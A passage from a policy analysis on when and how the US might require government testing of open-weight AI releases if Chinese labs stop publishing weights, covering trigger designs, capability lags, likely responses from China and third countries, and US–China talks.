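Suppose instead that Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November 2026, is the last strong Chinese release and no developer elsewhere releases strong open-weight models in place of the Chinese ones. The fourth quarter of 2026 still counts as a pass. The first two quarters of 2027 are misses, so the condition is met on 30 June and the test requirement starts on 30 July. On that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 332 days behind the closed frontier, up from 93 on 3 December 2026.

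An American model that trailed the frontier by 175 days, as Amazon's Ergo did, would at that point bring public access forward by 157 days. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the American model could complete tasks about 2.7 times as long as the Chinese model could. If the requirement took effect after only one missed quarter, it would start on 30 April and the 157 days would fall to 66, but that rule would also have raised a false alarm at the end of 2025.

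The trigger should lean towards firing early if the action it sets off is as mild as a short test. A false alarm would then delay a few models by a month, whereas a late alarm may allow the release of a model that nobody can recall. If the action were a ban, false alarms would also do serious harm, and officials would have good reason to wait for stronger evidence.

### Which score counts

The back-test result depends heavily on which index is used. In April 2026, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek published V4-Pro within days of each other. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days (about five months) behind on Epoch AI's scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, put V4-Pro only 2.2 months behind. These are different models, but an official who wanted a particular answer could have chosen a credible index that supported it.

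The trigger would look worse on private tests, where *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months. If that lag had persisted for two quarters, the trigger would have fired while nearly every leading Chinese laboratory was still publishing its weights. The same post found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, so a back-test that starts then favors the trigger.

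Officials could name the index a year in advance and use private questions, which would make it harder for a laboratory to pass by training for the test. They would soon have to replace the questions, though. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that a fixed set of benchmarks cannot compare models across eras, because the tests that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 no longer do so. Requiring two indexes to agree would reduce false alarms but delay the trigger in a real closure, which is the worse error.

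### A lead in one skill

In the last quarter of 2026, Chinese weights were closer to the frontier than in any other quarter of the back-test, but hacking looks different. In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind. By that estimate, a trigger based only on hacking would probably have recorded a miss for July to September, and could have fired on 31 December if no stronger hacking model had come out before then. By NIST's estimate of about four months, the quarter was a pass.

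The trigger in the worked example depends on the general ability of Chinese models, but American models are then tested for hacking and biology. If one of those skills were filtered out of every new Chinese model, the general score would stay high and the trigger would not go off, even though an American release could add a great deal to what attackers can do. A separate clock for each dangerous skill would fix this, but these clocks would rely on fewer tests and noisier scores than the general index, so they would go off wrongly more often.

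### Reopenings and the calendar

The requirement should end if one Chinese laboratory resumes open releases. But a reopening may last for only one launch, as Alibaba's did in 2026, so the rule could switch on and off within a year. Officials could reduce the confusion by finishing any test already under way.

Counting by calendar quarters creates a loophole. A foreign developer could publish on 1 January and again on 30 September and never go two quarters in a row without a release. If each release were just inside the six-month limit, the best foreign weights would be about 15 months behind on the day before the second release, and the trigger would still be off. A government or company could time its releases to keep American developers free of tests or to burden them with tests.

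CAISI could close the loophole by measuring every day how far behind the best downloadable foreign model was, with the requirement starting when the lag passed a set number of months. The requirement would then also depend on the right thing, how good a model people can download that day. The limit would still need to be generous, because on Epoch AI's scores the best downloadable Chinese model was more than nine months behind just before Kimi K2.5 came out.

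### The rush before the deadline

A trigger gives developers advance notice of a limit. In the closure example, the first empty quarter ends on 31 March 2027, so American developers would have four months to publish before the test requirement begins. A company with a nearly finished model would have a strong incentive to upload it in July. One such release would permanently increase the capability of the models criminals could download, at a time when no foreign model was available to make the limit pointless.

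The Chinese ministries faced a similar problem in October 2026. Their registration duty took effect on the day of the notice and covered exports that had begun but not finished. An American rule could likewise require 30 days' notice of any large open-weight release at all times, with no test attached. If the first quarter passed without a qualifying foreign release, officials could extend the notice period for the strongest models while they waited for the second quarter to end.

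Developers would want the opposite protection. Training a large model takes months, so a company that decided in January to build an open-weight model for August would have to guess whether Chinese developers would go two quarters without an open-weight release. It might ask for the right to publish under the rules that applied when training began. But that would exempt every model already in training, and those would be the first to outperform the old Chinese weights. A short test is easier to plan around than a possible ban, which is probably the best reason to keep the requirement mild.

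Recent American rules have been hard to plan around. Exporters had four months to prepare for the diffusion rule before the government dropped it. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an October order from the Department of Homeland Security that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of civilian federal purchasing. The order is narrower than the bans officials had debated, but it was unclear how it would apply to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, such as Brand and Lambert's example of Nvidia's Nemotron family.

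### A fixed threshold

A simpler rule would ignore foreign releases. It might require a government test for any open-weight model that, with its refusals removed, can compromise Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Developers could estimate whether the rule covered their models without studying Chinese launches, and foreign laboratories could not change whether it applied. Officials would not have to argue about why Beijing had ended open releases of frontier models.

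A fixed threshold becomes outdated once downloadable models pass it. If officials had set it at "The Last Ones", the institute's easier network, Kimi K3 would have passed it in July 2026, and American developers would then be waiting for tests of an ability that anyone could already download. No downloadable model is known to have reached the level of Zero Energy, so a threshold set there would have been useful in December 2026, even though Chinese laboratories were still publishing model weights. On the earlier rough forecast, it might stay useful only until spring 2027.

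The on/off trigger has a worse fault, which the back-test doesn't reveal. It can exempt an American model from testing because of Chinese releases, without considering anything about the American model itself. If Anthropic had decided to publish the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026, the trigger would have required no test, because Moonshot had published a weaker model a month earlier.

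Officials could combine the approaches by setting a fixed threshold and exempting any release whose developer shows that equally capable foreign weights are already available. Each exemption would cover only that release, so the limit would stay in place for the rest of the country. The diffusion rule's exemption worked in roughly this way for closed models.

| Case | On/off trigger | Fixed threshold | Threshold with exemption |
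|---|---|---|---|
| China publishing; US model no better than the best Chinese weights | No test | Test | No test |
| China publishing; US model at the closed frontier | No test | Test | Test |
| China closed two months ago; US model well ahead of the last Chinese weights | No test | Test | Test |
| China closed a year ago; US model well ahead of the last Chinese weights | Test | Test | Test |

The table assumes that the American model is above the fixed threshold in every case. If the aim is to test releases that add to what is already available, only the combined rule gives a sensible answer each time. To work, the rule would need to compare models on the dangerous skill itself, so that a filtered Chinese model with a high general score does not exempt an unfiltered American one. It should count only foreign weights, because American developers could otherwise exempt one another by each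 publishing a slightly stronger model. Developers should have to provide the evidence, and testers at CAISI should check it.

The combined rule still lets foreign laboratories lower the American standard. If a Chinese company published a model that could compromise Zero Energy, every American model of the same strength would qualify for the exemption, however harmful its abilities. An official who thinks an ability is too dangerous to spread, such as real help with a pandemic pathogen, could refuse any exemption for it. But once a foreign model offered that ability, blocking an American release would no longer keep it from the public, so the test would mostly serve to find out what the American model can do.

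After a Chinese closure, the exemption would narrow automatically, because new American models would be compared with older foreign weights and fewer would qualify. Officials would not need to prove that the Chinese frontier had closed or wait two quarters to be sure. If a foreign laboratory later released the weights of a stronger model, the exemption would widen again that day.

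## How China and other suppliers might respond to a US limit

Chinese laboratories or officials could reverse a closure, and they would consider US policy when deciding whether to do so. If the United States restricted American open-weight releases because new Chinese ones had stopped, the first Chinese laboratory to resume releasing weights would have the market for strong open models almost to itself. That advantage could lead Chinese laboratories to resume releases, which would remove the justification for the US limit.

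### Four combinations

In this table, a US limit means a rule that holds back American models stronger than anything people can already download.

| | China publishes its best weights | China withholds its best weights |
|---|---|---|
| **US publishes** | People can download both countries' models, and the strongest are Chinese, as in December 2026. Beijing gains more influence than Washington. Attackers and defenders everywhere get good tools. | People can download new American models and ageing Chinese ones. Washington gains users but becomes attackers' main source of new tools. Beijing keeps its technology and loses influence. |
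| **US limits** | People can download new Chinese models. Washington loses users, and prevents harm only from models stronger than the Chinese ones. Beijing gains the users and shares its technology with everyone. | People can download old weights and new models from third countries. Washington and Beijing both lose influence. Attackers get new abilities later, and so do defenders. |

An official who wants people to use American models should prefer the top right, where American companies fill the market that China has left, while one who worries most about criminals should prefer the bottom right. Hardly anyone in Washington would choose the bottom left, but a US limit adopted while China's frontier is closed could lead there if Chinese laboratories responded by publishing their weights.

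Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that outcome, arguing that ending American open releases "would redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models", because most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train a frontier model and will build on whatever is open. Chinese models already made up 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face. The prediction is reasonable while China publishes its models, but during a closure it depends on China starting to publish them again.

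### When a limit would undo itself

Suppose Beijing values winning the whole open-model market at 10 units. If American companies also publish their weights, China can win 60% of the market, so publishing is worth 6. If the United States limits its releases, China can win 90%, so publishing is worth 9. Beijing weighs this value against *S*, the harm to its security from letting foreigners have its best weights.

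- If *S* is below 6, China publishes whatever the United States does.
- If *S* is between 6 and 9, China withholds while American companies publish, and reopens once they stop.
- If *S* is above 9, China stays closed either way.

Only in the middle case would a US limit defeat its own purpose by leading China to resume publishing. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what an official could learn from a closure. If China closed while American companies were still publishing, *S* must be above 6, but it may or may not be above 9. The motive for the closure would help an official judge which is more likely. A government that had found its models could help make a pathogen would probably put *S* far above 9, whereas one that closed after a trade dispute might be easier to persuade to publish again.

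A company's own incentives are less clear. If it had closed its models to sell hosted access, a US limit would let it either release weights and win the users who need them, or keep selling access to customers who no longer had a new American open-weight alternative. With several companies in the market, at least one would probably release its weights, which would be enough to supply the users who need them. An order from Beijing to keep models closed would prevent that.

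Chinese laboratories could also reopen within days by uploading models they had already finished, while an American law might take a year or more to pass. In the earlier example for November 2027, an American release would bring public access forward by 254 days, and a Chinese reopening would bring it forward by 336 days (429 − 93). A limit that provoked a reopening would therefore leave criminals with a better model than the one it blocked.

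If Beijing would otherwise have kept its frontier models closed, and only days of access matter, the limit still reduces expected access as long as its chance of provoking a reopening is below 254 ÷ 336, or about 76%. An official who also counted the users lost to China would want that chance to be much lower.

### What Beijing has promised developing countries

A fully closed frontier would make some of China's commitments awkward to keep. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, is meant to close what Beijing calls the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to offer development finance before anyone proposed an alternative. The new organisation offers models instead of money, and its members already have many of them because the weights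 are public. Singapore, for example, built a recent model for its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen.

No major Western democracy joined China's international AI body, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China pitched it to poorer countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a criticism of American chip controls, but Pakistan could make the same complaint to Beijing if China stopped releasing open weights.

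An American limit would make these promises more valuable to China. A ministry in Nairobi that had lost both sources of new weights would be grateful to whichever country resumed releases first, and China could present the limit as proof that the United States was unreliable. But China could keep most of its promises without publishing its best models. Smaller open models and cheap hosted access would satisfy many members, and the October draft already offers members easier exports for joint projects. The organisation therefore gives more reason to expect continued releases of some kind than to expect China's frontier to reopen.

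### What might keep China closed

An American limit would also give Beijing new reasons to stay closed. If only Chinese laboratories published their models' weights, American companies and the American military could study and adapt China's best models without sharing their own. Some American politicians make the same complaint about Chinese use of Llama. The Z.ai engineer argues that publishing changes little because the United States already has stronger models, but that would no longer hold if Chinese models caught up in some important skill.

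Chinese officials also worry about misuse inside China. AsiaOne reported that the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Beijing, and that Chinese companies had responded by trying to build similar models. Beijing might keep the weights of a Chinese equivalent closed even if a US limit left the whole open-weight market to Chinese companies.

China's response could depend as much on how Washington explained its limit as on the limit itself. Webster suggested that Beijing may already rely on American laboratories to discover dangers first. If American testers published evidence that models above a certain level could attack power grids, Chinese officials could check it on their own models and might hold theirs back too. If Washington gave no evidence, or defended the limit as a way to keep technology from China, Chinese officials would be more likely to see a commercial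 opening. US officials who want China to keep its models closed therefore have a reason to publish test results.

### Suppliers outside both countries

Neither a US limit nor a Chinese order would bind developers in France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, but the record so far gives little sign that any of them could replace the Chinese laboratories. Hedlin cites a count of significant AI models developed in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. In the quarterly back-test described earlier, a Chinese laboratory published the leading non-US open model in all eight quarters from January 2025 to December 2026.

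France's Mistral is the most obvious candidate, since it led the world in open models before Llama and Qwen overtook it. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. South Korea's SK Telecom published a model with 519 billion parameters around the start of 2026. Kimi K3 is more than four times the size of either. Size is a poor measure of ability, but larger models take more money and chips to train and run, and these companies have less of both than Alibaba or the biggest American companies.

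Some third-country models also depend on Chinese ones. K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, was built from a Qwen model, as were the models from Singapore and Rio de Janeiro. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing open weights, these developers could keep using the old ones but would no longer get free improvements from new releases. Switzerland's Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that public institutions trained from scratch, does not depend on Chinese models, but it was never meant to compete at the frontier.

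A third-country supplier could still matter if it beat the last open-weight Chinese model, even if it didn't match China's unpublished ones. That last open model would not improve unless somebody trained it further. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published it, so a developer that stayed twelve months behind the frontier would overtake it about ten months after its release. From then on, the best downloadable model would stay a year behind instead of falling further back.

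This caps what a US limit could withhold. An American model 175 days behind the frontier would be 190 days ahead of that developer's, and at METR's rate it could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long. Without the third-country developer, the same American release two years after closure would be 619 days ahead of the old Chinese weights and could handle tasks about 50 times as long. A second-rate foreign laboratory that publishes regularly would therefore greatly reduce what a US limit withholds.

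A US limit might also strengthen foreign laboratories that publish their weights. Customers who wanted new weights would turn to them, and investors would follow. An American start-up could even move abroad to publish, though Beijing's treatment of Manus, which had moved to Singapore, shows that a home government can still act against a company that leaves. Washington would have some influence over foreign developers because most of them train on American chips. The 2025 diffusion rule claimed authority over closed weights that foreign companies had trained on such chips, and a later rule could make the same claim about published weights, though France would certainly object.

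The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the model's developer must assess and reduce that risk even if it releases the weights. The Act does not require a licence to publish, so Mistral could still release a model that a US limit would stop an American company from releasing.

### What Trump and Xi agreed to discuss

Washington could avoid some of these problems if Beijing agreed to limit releases too. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set up a new dialogue in September 2026, but it has mostly covered subjects other than open weights.

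On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the US kept chip controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, out of the talks. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two countries created a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

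Neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each would have to tell the other. The reported outcomes do not mention open weights. The Straits Times had expected the talks to cover military risks, the copying of American models and chip restrictions (*AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

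The dialogue has since moved slightly closer to the subject. On 10 November Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That could include models whose developers plan to publish them. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported no commitment to slow development. The next round was due in November, and it is unclear whether it took place. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the next day that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in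 mid-December.

On 23 July, ministers from the 21 economies of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum that includes the US and China, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The phrase doesn't require a particular test, but a negotiator could use it to propose one.

Abiri (2026) suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. Open-weight releases would fit naturally into that discussion, since a developer cannot fix a model after publishing its weights.

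### What parallel limits would need

The United States could not yet keep its side of such a bargain, because the government has no general power to require approval for open releases. Beijing could hold back a release through its export catalogue once the draft takes effect, but Congress would have to act before an American negotiator could make a similar promise. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

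The US and China would also need to agree on which models to cover. Both have used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the US in its rescinded diffusion rule and China in its draft, so that number would be easy to adopt. But a compute limit would miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities, so a shared test for those capabilities would be better. Biology may be the easiest place to start. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and Chinese scholars have proposed barring the publication of weights that would help people make them.

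Hedlin argues that agreement is easier when both countries have frontier open models, because their commitments are comparable. If the US proposed limits while American companies had little to publish, China could see the proposal as a way to cripple its industry. By this reasoning, adopting a US limit before negotiations would weaken the American position, since the US would be offering to stop something it had already stopped. A limit that took effect only if China accepted a similar one would avoid this problem, but China would then control the timing.

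Compliance with a limit on publishing weights would be unusually easy to check. Anyone can download published weights, so American testers could have a copy within hours and measure the model's abilities, as they did with Kimi K3, without inspectors in China. But a Chinese company could privately give a foreign army the same file on a few hard drives, and satellites would not detect the transfer. An agreement should therefore cover only publication, which both sides can verify. That would still address the danger from criminals who depend on downloads, but not transfers between states.

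If the weights of a flagship Chinese model appeared on a file-sharing network and nobody admitted to uploading them, Beijing could call it a theft, and Washington might suspect a deliberate release. The new incident channel would help if the two governments agreed to treat a leak of frontier weights as an incident that the country concerned must report quickly.

Neither country could undo a breach, but each could decide again with every new generation of models. A government that allowed one forbidden release would win users for a few months and lose the other's restraint on every later model. An American exemption for models with foreign equivalents would make part of that response automatic. The threat of losing the other's restraint deters a breach only while both governments value it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list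 mistrust among the obstacles even to an alert system, which would require much less of either side.

A deal between the US and China would also last only until another country caught up. If Mistral published a model above the agreed level, American and Chinese companies would both press their governments to let them compete. France is not in APEC or the Shanghai organisation, so the two governments would have to bring it in separately, and probably South Korea and the Emirates as well. These countries are now far enough behind that a bilateral limit on only the strongest models could hold for a while without them.
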